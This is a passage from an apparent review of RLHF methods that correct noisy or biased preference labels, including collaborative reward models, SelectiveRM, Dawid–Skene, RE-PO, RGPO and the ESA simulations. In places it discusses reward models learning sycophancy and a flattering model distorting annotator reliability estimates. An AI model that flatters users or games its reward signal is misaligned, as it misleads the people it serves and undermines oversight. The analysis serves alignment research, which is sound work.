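With 40% of labels flipped, the unbiased loss did worse than guessing, so a uniform correction can fail badly when errors follow a pattern. The flip-aware loss also did well with larger models. At the same flip rate, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.0% to 78.9%, and its win rate against the starting model from 56.1% to 68.5%.

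The test suits the method, however, because the simulated errors came from a logistic model of the same kind of features that the method uses to find them. Xu and colleagues tried to make the task harder by giving the method only the length features, but its estimates still correlated at 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Oddly, accuracy was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, perhaps because a regular pattern of errors is easier to detect when it is more common. Real annotators may err for reasons that length and predictability don't capture, such as not knowing about toxins in rice.

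The small model's win rates should also be read with caution. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the standard loss had near-chance accuracy but still produced a policy that won 64% of comparisons with its starting point. The flip-aware policy won 70%, a much smaller advantage than the accuracies suggest.

The theory doesn't show that the method can recover the right preferences and flip probabilities when it starts with errors in both, and this gap matters in practice. One proof shows that the method recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and another shows that it recovers the right flip probabilities if the preferences are already correct.

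### Why a high loss suggests a wrong label

A developer can also discard a suspect label instead of reducing its influence. Most selection methods use the loss to identify suspect labels, because a reward model tends to learn patterns that recur across many pairs before it memorises exceptions. If it has learned that people prefer helpful answers, a label in favour of an unhelpful one will have a high loss.

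How suspicious a high-loss label is depends on the pair. If annotators slip one time in ten, a label for B is a slip 92% of the time on a pair where 99% of people would prefer A, but only 31% of the time where 80% would. The other labels for B are genuine minority preferences. These percentages assume that the reward model predicts people's preferences correctly. In the rice example, a careful annotator might reject a polished answer because its fourth paragraph gives a dangerous storage time. A reward model that has not learned to spot the error will assign this label a high loss, even though training on the label would help it learn to do so.

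An early selection method averaged the scores of several reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and defined preference strength as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The gap was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the rejected answer scored higher on average even after the models had trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice.

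GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest preference strength, 54% of those with strength near zero, and only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. The developers could therefore reverse the most suspicious labels and smooth the ambiguous ones. The strong correlation with GPT-4 suggests that preference strength helps identify obvious mistakes, but GPT-4 may share some of the annotators' biases, and the ten reward models almost certainly do because they were trained on the same labels.

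### Two reward models that choose each other's data

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss of each HH-RLHF pair over several rounds of training. Most pairs had a low and stable loss. Some had a consistently high loss, and the researchers describe these as potentially difficult or noisy, since the loss cannot separate the two. The loss of others fluctuated, and many of these were also hard for people to judge. A policy optimised against a reward model trained on the half of the data with the lowest and most stable loss outperformed one whose reward model was trained on the full dataset.

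A reward model that filters its own data can entrench its own mistakes, because it discards the labels that might correct them. Collaborative reward modelling tries to avoid this with two reward models. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Each model scores every pair and computes σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), its probability for the recorded choice.
2. Each model selects the pairs with the highest probabilities. The share it keeps is 1 − η, where η is an estimate of the noise rate.
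3. Each model trains on the pairs that the other selected.

The method also orders pairs by difficulty, starting with those that have the widest reward margins, so that the two models improve at a similar pace. In an ablation, this combination worked better than letting a model select its own data.

Zhang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on three preference datasets, each with its original labels, with 20% of the labels flipped at random, and with 40% flipped. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench after training on HH-RLHF.

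| Method | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Label smoothing | 69.8% | 69.3% | 57.2% |
| Unbiased loss | 74.0% | 69.2% | 62.8% |
| Collaborative reward modelling | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The improvement over the standard loss was 11 points with the original labels and 10 points with 40% of them flipped, so removing the added errors can't fully explain it. HH-RLHF already contains many errors, and the easy-to-hard ordering may help for reasons unrelated to noise. The improvement was much smaller on HH-RLHF's own test set, where accuracy with 40% of labels flipped rose only from 60.0% to 61.1%.

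The gains carried over to policies. With reward models trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer on 44% of helpfulness prompts, up from 32% with the standard loss, and preferred the reference answer on 14%, down from 25%. The unbiased loss gave similar results, at 41% and 16%. A version for direct preference optimisation, trained with 40% of the labels flipped, won on 80% of the same prompts, compared with 70% for standard training.

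The second model is only partly independent of the first. It can catch mistakes that come from the first model's starting weights or the particular batches it trained on, but both models learn from the same annotators. If most annotators prefer flattering answers, each model will select labels that favor those answers for the other to train on.

### Leaving inconsistent labels unmatched

Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM judges a label partly by its neighbours. It works with ratings of individual answers, which the researchers reduce to two values, such as safe and unsafe. The method borrows from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. Here, the "material" is the recorded labels, and the destinations are the reward model's predictions. Matching the label of answer i to the prediction for answer j costs

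C(i, j) = ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + ℓ(label of i, prediction for j)

where z is a fixed numerical representation of the prompt and answer. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the prediction fits the label. Standard optimal transport has to match every label somewhere, so wrong labels still influence training. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a share κ of the total and leaves out the most expensive labels.

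Suppose an answer labelled "safe" sits among near-identical answers that the reward model rates as 90% likely to be unsafe. Matching this label to any of them carries a penalty of about 2.3, because the texts are close but the prediction contradicts the label. An "unsafe" label in the same place would carry a penalty of about 0.1. The method could also match the "safe" label to a distant answer that the model rates as safe, but the penalty would then include the difference between the texts. When only 80% of the labels need a match, the isolated "safe" label will probably go unused. The method then updates the reward model on the matched labels and repeats the process with the model's new predictions.

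Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and compared SelectiveRM with standard training and 15 methods from the wider research on noisy labels. The table gives R², the share of variation in the unflipped test labels that the reward model explains. ILDE, which estimates a distribution over possible labels for each item, was the strongest of the other methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
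|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

The advantage over standard training is large on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF, but the advantage over ILDE is small on all three datasets. In an ablation, partial transport without the text distances reached 0.279, 0.450 and 0.751. Discarding labels therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and comparing similar texts adds a little more.

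In the downstream test, the researchers optimised policies against the reward models for 20 steps and had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether the answers to harmful requests were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers judged safe rose from 72.7% to 74.5%, from 21.7% to 26.8% and from 65.8% to 68.4% on three benchmarks. The gains for LLaMA2-7B were between 1 and 4 points. These improvements are modest, and the better Qwen2.5-7B policy still gave unsafe answers most of the time on the second benchmark.

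SelectiveRM has a setting, κ, that determines how many labels it discards. Performance was best when κ was close to the true share of correct labels, and the researchers set it using Cleanlab's estimate of that share. They motivate the method with instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the example, but their simulation flips labels at a fixed rate for each of the two label values. Additional tests with unequal rates, such as 10% one way and 20% the other, gave similar results, but errors were still random among labels with the same value.

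### What artificial flips leave untested

Nearly all of these tests add errors to a dataset and treat the original labels as correct. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs selected uniformly at random. This is useful because the researchers know exactly which labels are wrong and can measure how well a method handles them.

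Uniform flips are also the easiest errors to detect. Even at a flip rate of 40%, correct labels remain the majority on every kind of prompt, so a wrong label stands out against its neighbours. Labels that reflect a shared bias don't stand out, so a method that removes 90% of random flips might remove none of the labels that reward flattery.

Artificial flips also can't show whether a filter discards minority preferences. If a fifth of annotators prefer blunt advice, a method that has only the labels can't distinguish their labels from 20% noise. Experiments with the original labels, such as those on HH-RLHF, include real biases and differences of taste. But researchers score the results with held-out labels from similar annotators or with an AI judge, and neither reliably distinguishes a corrected error from a discarded minority preference.

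### When most of the labels are wrong

Suppose that across hundreds of prompts about food safety, 70% of labels favour a reassuring false answer. A reward model that fits these labels gives the false answer a probability of 70%, so each correct label has a loss of 1.20 and each wrong one 0.36. A filter that removes the 30% of these labels with the highest loss will remove every correct one. The remaining labels all favour the false answer, so they don't limit how far its score can rise.

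The other methods have the same problem. R3M gives its adjustments to the correct labels first because the reward model contradicts them. SelectiveRM leaves them unmatched because similar prompts carry the opposite label. In principle, the flip-aware loss could assign these prompts a flip probability above one half and reverse their labels, but nothing favors this explanation over the simpler one that people like the false answer.

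More data would not settle the question. If 68% of labels favour A, at least three explanations fit equally well:

| Flip rate | True preference for A | Resulting share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% |

The first two disagree about the size of the gap, and the last reverses the ranking. All three give the labels the same probability, so no loss based on that probability can distinguish them. A developer can rule out the last by assuming that annotators are right more often than not on every kind of prompt, but this assumption excludes majority bias. To choose between the first two, the developer needs a further assumption, for example that some pairs are so clear that everyone would agree about them. The share of dissenting labels on those pairs would then reveal the flip rate, if that rate is the same everywhere and the developer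 can identify the clear pairs without relying on the votes. Records of who gave each label can add information about each annotator's reliability, but none of these methods uses them. The developer can also pay for a few trusted labels. *CleanRM* (2026) uses such labels to calibrate the noise rate of each item, and leaves calibration without them to future work.

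## Judging annotators by agreement with others or with themselves

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate how reliable each annotator is and trust some more than others. Without an answer key, the developer has to compare an annotator's labels with other people's, or with the same annotator's labels from another occasion.

### Why a majority can beat its members

Suppose nine annotators label the same pair, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

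P(majority right) = sum over k from 5 to 9 of C(9, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(9 − k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k annotators out of nine. At p = 0.7, the majority is right 90% of the time. At p = 0.4, it is right only 27% of the time, so it does worse than a single annotator. With 101 annotators, the two figures become more than 99.9% and about 2%.

Shared errors break the assumption of independence. Suppose each annotator is right 90% of the time on three quarters of prompts, but only 10% of the time on the rest, where a popular misconception misleads them. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority vote of nine annotators is right on only about 75% of prompts, because it is almost always wrong on the misleading quarter.

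### The Dawid–Skene method

A simple majority also wastes information when some annotators are more accurate than others. If a developer knew each annotator's accuracy p, the best rule would weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)). An annotator who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs seven of the second. An annotator who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

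A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate accuracies and correct labels together in 1979. In its simplest form, which gives each annotator a single accuracy, it works as follows:

1. Guess the better answer in each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the share of their labels that match the guesses.
3. Use the accuracies as weights to recalculate the probability that each answer is the better one.
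4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each match by its probability, until the estimates stop changing.

Judging annotators by their agreement with others can work well even if most of them are useless. Suppose three of nine annotators are right 90% of the time and the other six guess. A simple majority vote of all nine is right 82% of the time. But any two of the good annotators agree on 82% of comparisons, while a guesser agrees with anyone on only 50%, so the good annotators can be identified from their agreement rates. A majority vote of those three is right 97% of the time.

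Gao and Zhou (2013) proved in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that the method's error rate can fall exponentially as the number of annotators grows. Their guarantee needs many items per annotator and a suitable starting guess. Their procedure for finding that guess fails when the two labels are equally common, as they normally are when software shows the two answers in random order. They also warn that majority voting works better when the assumptions about annotators are wrong.

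### Why agreement can't rule out the reverse

For two annotators with different accuracies, p and q, the earlier formula for agreement becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

When annotators make errors independently, replacing each annotator's accuracy p with 1 − p leaves their expected agreement rates unchanged. If any two of three annotators agree on 82% of response pairs, then either each is right 90% of the time or each is right 10% of the time.

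More data doesn't settle the matter. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, the probability of the votes on a pair is

½ · P(votes if A is better) + ½ · P(votes if B is better)

Replacing every annotator's accuracy p with 1 − p swaps the two terms and leaves their sum unchanged. Two explanations therefore fit any set of votes equally well, and the second reverses every correct label and every accuracy in the first. Gao and Zhou show that their algorithm may settle on either one. They choose the explanation in which the average accuracy is above one half, which is correct only if annotators are better than chance on average.

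Majority bias can make this assumption false. Suppose that on questions about food safety, six of nine annotators choose the reassuring false answer 90% of the time, while the other three choose the true one 90% of the time. The average accuracy is 37%, so Dawid–Skene picks the reversed account. It estimates the three informed annotators' accuracy at 10% and counts their votes for the true answer as evidence for the false one. A simple majority vote would find the true answer on 9% of these prompts, but Dawid–Skene finds it on fewer than 0.1%.

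The method can also fail when the average annotator is well above chance. Suppose all nine annotators are right 90% of the time on ordinary prompts, but a fifth of prompts contain a false belief, and on these the same six usually choose the answer that agrees with the user. The six are right 74% of the time overall and the other three 90%. Dawid–Skene accepts the agreeable answer as correct on nearly all of the prompts with a false belief, so it estimates accuracies of roughly 90% for the six and 74% for the three. It then gives each of the three most accurate annotators less than half the weight of each of the others, even on ordinary prompts. The next section describes a simulation from *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in which a biased majority causes the method to fail.

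### RE-PO: comparing annotators with the model

Dawid–Skene needs several annotators to label the same pairs, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by comparing each label with the prediction of the language model in training. Let p be the model's probability for the recorded choice and η the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is

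w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the model to minimise −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), which counts the label partly towards each answer. The second moves the annotator's estimated reliability towards the average w of their recent labels.

With η = 0.9, a label's w is 0.99 if the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 90%, 0.50 if it gives 10%, and 0.08 if it gives 1%. The label's push on the score gap is w − p, the same as under the flip-aware loss in the previous section with a flip rate of 1 − η.

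Cao and colleagues give an example of a label with a w of 0.04. The prompt asked for the topic of a text as a single number and nothing else. Both answers gave the correct number, 13, but the preferred one then invented and solved further problems, some of them wrongly.

The researchers added RE-PO to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and three of its variants, IPO, SimPO and CPO. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts, without adding noise. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a public test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The win rates are adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

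| Method | Mistral: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO | Llama 3: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the standard version in all eight comparisons, though label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of them. The unbiased loss, which Cao and colleagues tested with DPO, scored below standard training on both models. RE-PO's largest gain, seven points for Mistral with DPO, depends heavily on the initial reliability setting. The win rate was 35.5% with a setting of 0.9, but about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

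These experiments provide little evidence about judging annotators, because the data doesn't identify them. Cao and colleagues treated every label as the work of one "virtual annotator", so RE-PO in effect learned a single flip rate for the whole dataset. They used real identities in a smaller experiment on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. There, RE-PO rated most annotators as highly reliable and a minority as much less so. It raised the DPO win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and a second AI judge gave similar results. These gains are about as large as those with a single virtual annotator. Without a comparison on MultiPref that ignores identities, it is hard to say whether knowing who gave each label helped.

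Cao and colleagues also tested the reliability estimates by taking GPT-4o's labels as the truth and flipping a growing share of labels for one or two simulated annotators. The estimates stayed close to the annotators' actual reliability. But, as with most artificial noise, the errors were unrelated to what the answers said.

In theory, RE-PO finds each annotator's true reliability from any starting value, provided that the model's probabilities already match the correct preferences. This removes the symmetry in Dawid–Skene because the model's probabilities determine which account is treated as right, but it also makes the reliability estimates depend on the model being right. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could give high confidence to wrong labels. This would likely happen with a model that has learned to flatter users, since it would assign low probability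 to honest annotators' labels and so lower their estimated reliability.

### RGPO: Dawid–Skene with ties

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. Its system, RGPO, lets each annotator vote for A, B or a tie. For each annotator, it estimates a three-by-three table of the probability of each vote given each true preference. The table can capture habits such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult. RGPO then picks the most probable true preference for each pair and discards the pair if that preference is a tie. An annotator's reliability is the probability of a correct vote, averaged over the three possible true preferences.

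A second step gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. RGPO ignores tie votes, adds up the reliabilities on each side, and computes s, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split (one minus the entropy of the split). The pair's weight in training is

weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

At the default λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. The weighting is fairly mild, since even an evenly split pair keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

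Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on real disagreements, again without added noise. The table shows the results for MultiPref, with the standard method first and RGPO second. Arena-Hard is a test of 500 difficult prompts.

| Method | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3% | 43.7 → 46.6% | 50.8 → 52.0% | 78.2 → 77.1% |
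| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3% | 36.1 → 37.6% | 73.1 → 80.1% | 82.8 → 85.2% |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9% | 51.9 → 53.1% | 54.6 → 55.8% | 81.3 → 80.9% |

Most of the gains were between one and three points, and two of the Qwen results were slightly worse. On HelpSteer2, the gains were larger with SimPO, but only because ordinary SimPO training had failed badly. Llama's Arena-Hard win rate was 36.9% before any of this training, 6.1% after ordinary SimPO, and 26.1% with RGPO.

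HelpSteer2 also doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all ratings in the same list position as if they came from one person. They argue that scoring differs systematically between positions. That may be true, but a position's reliability score doesn't measure the reliability of any individual annotator.

Most of the improvement came from the Dawid–Skene step. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, removing it cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 38.3% to 35.8%, while removing the weights cut it only to 37.5%. When λ varied between 0.5 and 3, the win rate ranged from 36.1% to 39.1% with no clear trend, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

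The Dawid–Skene step mainly discarded contested pairs. RGPO counted 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, so it had about a fifth fewer pairs for training. Huang and colleagues found that RGPO did better than dropping the labels that annotators had marked as unsure, but those were only 4% of the labels. A fairer test would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes. If that worked equally well, the reliability estimates would be adding little.

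Discarding contested pairs probably also removes many that reflect differences of taste, a loss these benchmarks don't measure. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they sampled in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to matters such as length and complexity. Neither RGPO nor RE-PO was tested in a setting where most annotators shared an error.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

An annotator who disagrees with everyone else may be careless, or may be the only one who knows a relevant fact, such as that rice can contain toxins. Checking whether the annotator gives the same answer when asked the same question twice can help distinguish the two without relying on anyone else's vote.

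Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found large inconsistencies within individual annotators' ratings. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the model offers to help. In PluriHarms, they identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. About 17% of annotators' ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0.

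To study the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, they used a broader measure. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

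inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from the same annotator

A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings within a theme are no more alike than any others, and a low value means they cluster.

This measure can penalise careful judgement. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 looks more consistent than someone who rates a request for safety advice differently from a request for instructions.

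The detailed results suggest that removing the inconsistent annotators had smaller effects than the headline figures, which are a changed majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and a shift of about 13 points in the average rating. The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. Dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

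To reach a verdict on each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Drawing only from the consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The paper doesn't explain the 18.6%, but it matches the two counts added together (28 of 150).

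Even 11% may be high for an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately favoured borderline prompts, where a slightly different panel can change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed, which would show how many change by chance.

When an annotator changes a verdict, the change doesn't show which verdict was right. The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, so filtering out the less consistent ones makes the panel stricter. That is an improvement if the lenient ratings came from people who weren't paying attention, but not if they came from people who weighed each prompt separately. Ratings varied widely on one prompt, a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A nurse or someone in danger could ask it, and measuring consistency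 can't determine how harmful it is. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

Repeating identical items avoids the problem with themes and is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

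Even a perfect repeat test can't detect bias. If an annotator's errors are independent from one occasion to the next, the formula for agreement between annotators also applies to repeats. An annotator who is right 70% of the time repeats their answer 58% of the time, and so does one who is right 30% of the time. An annotator who always picks the friendly but false answer repeats it every time. A filter that requires high self-agreement would keep this annotator and drop the one who is right 70% of the time.

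Removing careless annotators can therefore strengthen a majority bias. Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the false answer about the rice, 20% always choose the true one, and 20% guess. The false answer gets 70% of the votes. If a filter removes all the guessers and nobody else, that share rises to 75%, and the false answer's lead in the reward model's score grows from 0.85 to 1.10.

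## Filtering annotators against an independent signal

A reference signal such as a safety rule can reveal an error that most annotators make every time, which measures of agreement and consistency cannot. Such a signal usually covers only a small part of a dataset (if it covered everything, the developer could train on it directly), but annotators who contradict it there may also be unreliable on the rest.

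In February 2026, two researchers at the University of Waterloo proposed Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), an algorithm based on this idea. They tested it in simulations, where they could define the true objective, called the latent reward, and hide it from the learner.

### Why a better learner does worse

In ESA's model of feedback, every annotator gives each action a numerical score:

score = latent reward + the annotator's bias + random noise

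Averaging many scores removes the noise but leaves the average bias. A learner that optimises this average well can provably do very badly on the latent reward.

The proof uses regret, the total reward a learner has lost by not choosing the best action every time. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Now let the biased average favour the wrong action, and let δ be its lead over the next best. Every time the learner picks something else, its regret on the observed scores rises by at least δ, so it can't do this more than (observed regret / δ) times. In all the other rounds it picks the wrong action, which costs Δ in latent reward each time. Therefore

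latent regret ≥ Δ · (T − observed regret / δ)

If observed regret grows more slowly than T, latent regret must grow in proportion to T.

For example, eight of ten annotators might give the false but reassuring answer about the rice a score of 1 and the true answer a score of 0, while the other two do the opposite. The average scores are then 0.8 and 0.2, so δ is 0.6. A learner with an observed regret of 300 after 10,000 rounds gave the true answer 500 times and the false one 9,500 times. A learner with an observed regret of 3,000 over the same number of rounds gave the true answer 5,000 times, so it does much better on the latent reward.

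The theorem applies only if the bias changes which action looks best, so annotators who overrate every answer by the same amount do no harm. In RLHF, the KL penalty also stops the policy from fully maximising the feedback, so the result describes what happens as τ becomes small.

### How ESA weights annotators

ESA starts by giving all annotators equal weight. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner takes an action, and every annotator scores it.
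2. With a small probability, usually 10% in the tests, the system also obtains a score z for the action from the reference signal.
3. After such a check, the system multiplies each annotator's weight by exp(−η · |score − z|), where η is the update rate, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
4. The learner trains on the weighted average of the annotators' scores.

The reference signal affects the reward only through the annotators' weights, so it doesn't need to cover most actions. Those weights don't depend on how many annotators agree with each other.

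How fast the biased annotators lose influence depends on the margin γ, the amount by which their average distance from z exceeds that of truthful annotators. Each check shrinks the ratio of biased to truthful weight by a factor of about e^(−ηγ), so after n checks

biased weight / truthful weight ≤ (number biased / number truthful) · e^(−ηγn)

With eight of ten annotators biased, an update rate of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the bound on the biased share of the weight falls as follows:

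| Checks | Biased share of the weight, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 14 | 50% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 60 | 1% |

Sixty checks take about 600 rounds if the system checks one round in ten. The size of the biased majority has little effect, and 85 checks would be enough even if 98 of 100 annotators were biased. The margin matters much more, because halving it doubles the number of checks needed.

The bound treats all members of a group as equally far from z, which can be badly wrong. For example, one of the eight biased annotators might match the reference signal as well as the truthful ones do, while the other seven match it slightly less well than before, keeping the average margin at 0.2. The seven would lose almost all their weight, but the eighth would keep as much as each truthful annotator, so the biased group's share would never fall below a third.

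The weights of equally truthful annotators also diverge, because their random errors differ and the effects on their weights multiply from check to check. If their distances from z vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, then after 400 checks a gap of one standard deviation between two annotators gives one about 17 times the weight of the other. After a long run, very few annotators can therefore hold most of the weight, and their random errors no longer average out.

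### The gridworld and Hopper tests

The first test was a gridworld, a ten-by-ten board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, stepping into lava costs 50, and each step costs 0.1. One square holds "candy", which has no real value. Eight in ten annotators praised the candy and played down the lava. This is how the two squares looked under each way of combining the scores, assuming that the honest annotators reported the latent reward exactly:

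| Square | Latent reward | Biased score | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | −0.1 | +10 | +8.0 | +10 |
| Lava | −50 | −1 | −10.8 | −1 |

Agents trained on either the average or the median learned to pursue the candy. The median, which statisticians often recommend because a few extreme scores can't move it, reflects only the majority's view here. It obscures the danger of the lava even more than the average does.

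ESA's reference signal was a safety rule that scores lava at −50. The biased annotators' scores for lava were off by 49 points, so at an update rate of 0.5, a single check divided their weight by about 44 billion. The agent then ignored their praise for the candy and learned a safe route. Because the rule contains no information about candy, ESA discounted that praise only because the same annotators had misreported the lava, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that the biased annotators would both praise the candy and misreport the lava.

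Such a large penalty is also risky, because ESA doesn't scale the distances. One wrong reading of −1 from the reference signal would remove the honest annotators just as quickly.

The second test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. Eight of the ten annotators were "lazy" and gave lower scores the faster the robot moved. The average score fell by about 0.6 per unit of speed, so an agent trained on it learned to stand still. With ESA, the robot reached a speed above 2.0 and did about as well as one trained on the latent reward.

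That success is hard to interpret because it isn't clear what the reference signal was. The text describes a simple progress check of whether the robot moves forward when it makes an effort, but the experiment's settings list the internal signal as "Latent Reward (Ground Truth)". With 50,000 training steps and a 10% chance of a check, ESA would have used the true reward about 5,000 times. A developer with that much access to the true reward could train on it directly, at least in part. A rough progress check might also work, since lazy annotators give moving robots conspicuously low scores, but if the settings are right, this experiment didn't test one.

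### From no biased annotators to all of them

The third test was a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among ten fixed actions. The learner doesn't have to move around, which allows a cleaner comparison with consensus methods. The researchers ran 5,000 rounds with ten annotators, repeated each condition 20 times, and varied the share of biased annotators. Their comparisons included Dawid–Skene, the method from the previous section that infers reliability from agreement.

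| Biased annotators | Dawid–Skene | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Very low regret | Slightly higher regret |
| 20% | Close to optimal | Also good |
| 40% | Sometimes chose the wrong action | Regret near zero |
| 60% | Regret grew in proportion to time | Regret levelled off |
| 80% | No better than plain averaging | Regret levelled off |
| 100% | Failed | Failed |

Consensus failed somewhere between 40% and 60%. This is consistent with the previous section, since Dawid–Skene assumes that the average annotator is better than chance. Below 50%, consensus did nearly as well as ESA or slightly better, and it needed no reference signal. The size of the errors may explain some of the trouble at 40%, because a minority with extreme enough scores can move an average. Dawid–Skene was designed for categories, so its results on numerical scores depend on how the researchers adapted it.

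ESA worked reasonably well with an imperfect reference signal. Adding noise to the signal steadily increased regret, but even at the highest noise level (a standard deviation of 2.0), regret grew more slowly than time. ESA took longer to find the biased annotators with an update rate of 0.1, but raising the rate from 0.5 to 2.0 made little difference.

The researchers' explanation for the 100% case can't be right. They say every annotator's weight tends to zero, so the agent falls back on a random policy and does not learn the biased objective. But ESA weights annotators only relative to each other, rescaling the weights to add up to one after every check, so they can't all approach zero. If all ten annotators are equally far from the reference signal, each keeps a weight of 0.1, and the learner trains on the plain average of biased scores. If one is slightly closer, that annotator eventually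 gets all the weight.

A real safeguard would need an absolute standard. For instance, a developer could stop training when even the best annotator's average distance from the reference signal exceeds some limit.

### Imitating the annotators

One alternative to learning a reward is to imitate the people who give feedback. The researchers tested a simplified version of generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that trains an agent until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrators'. The imitation agent copied the biased majority and earned a latent reward of about 0.94, compared with 2.13 for ESA.

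It is hard to judge how large that difference is, because the researchers don't name the test environment, the share of biased annotators or the best possible score. They say only that the imitated behaviour is that of a sycophantic majority. The setting is most likely the bandit, because they report the result after the other bandit results, and a successful run in the gridworld should earn nearly 20.

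The result is also weak evidence about whether imitation is worse than learning a reward, because ESA had a reference signal and the imitation agent did not. An agent that imitated only the annotators who passed the checks might have done well. Without filtering, imitation may even be safer, because it reproduces the annotators' split instead of always following the majority.

### Annotators who pass the checks

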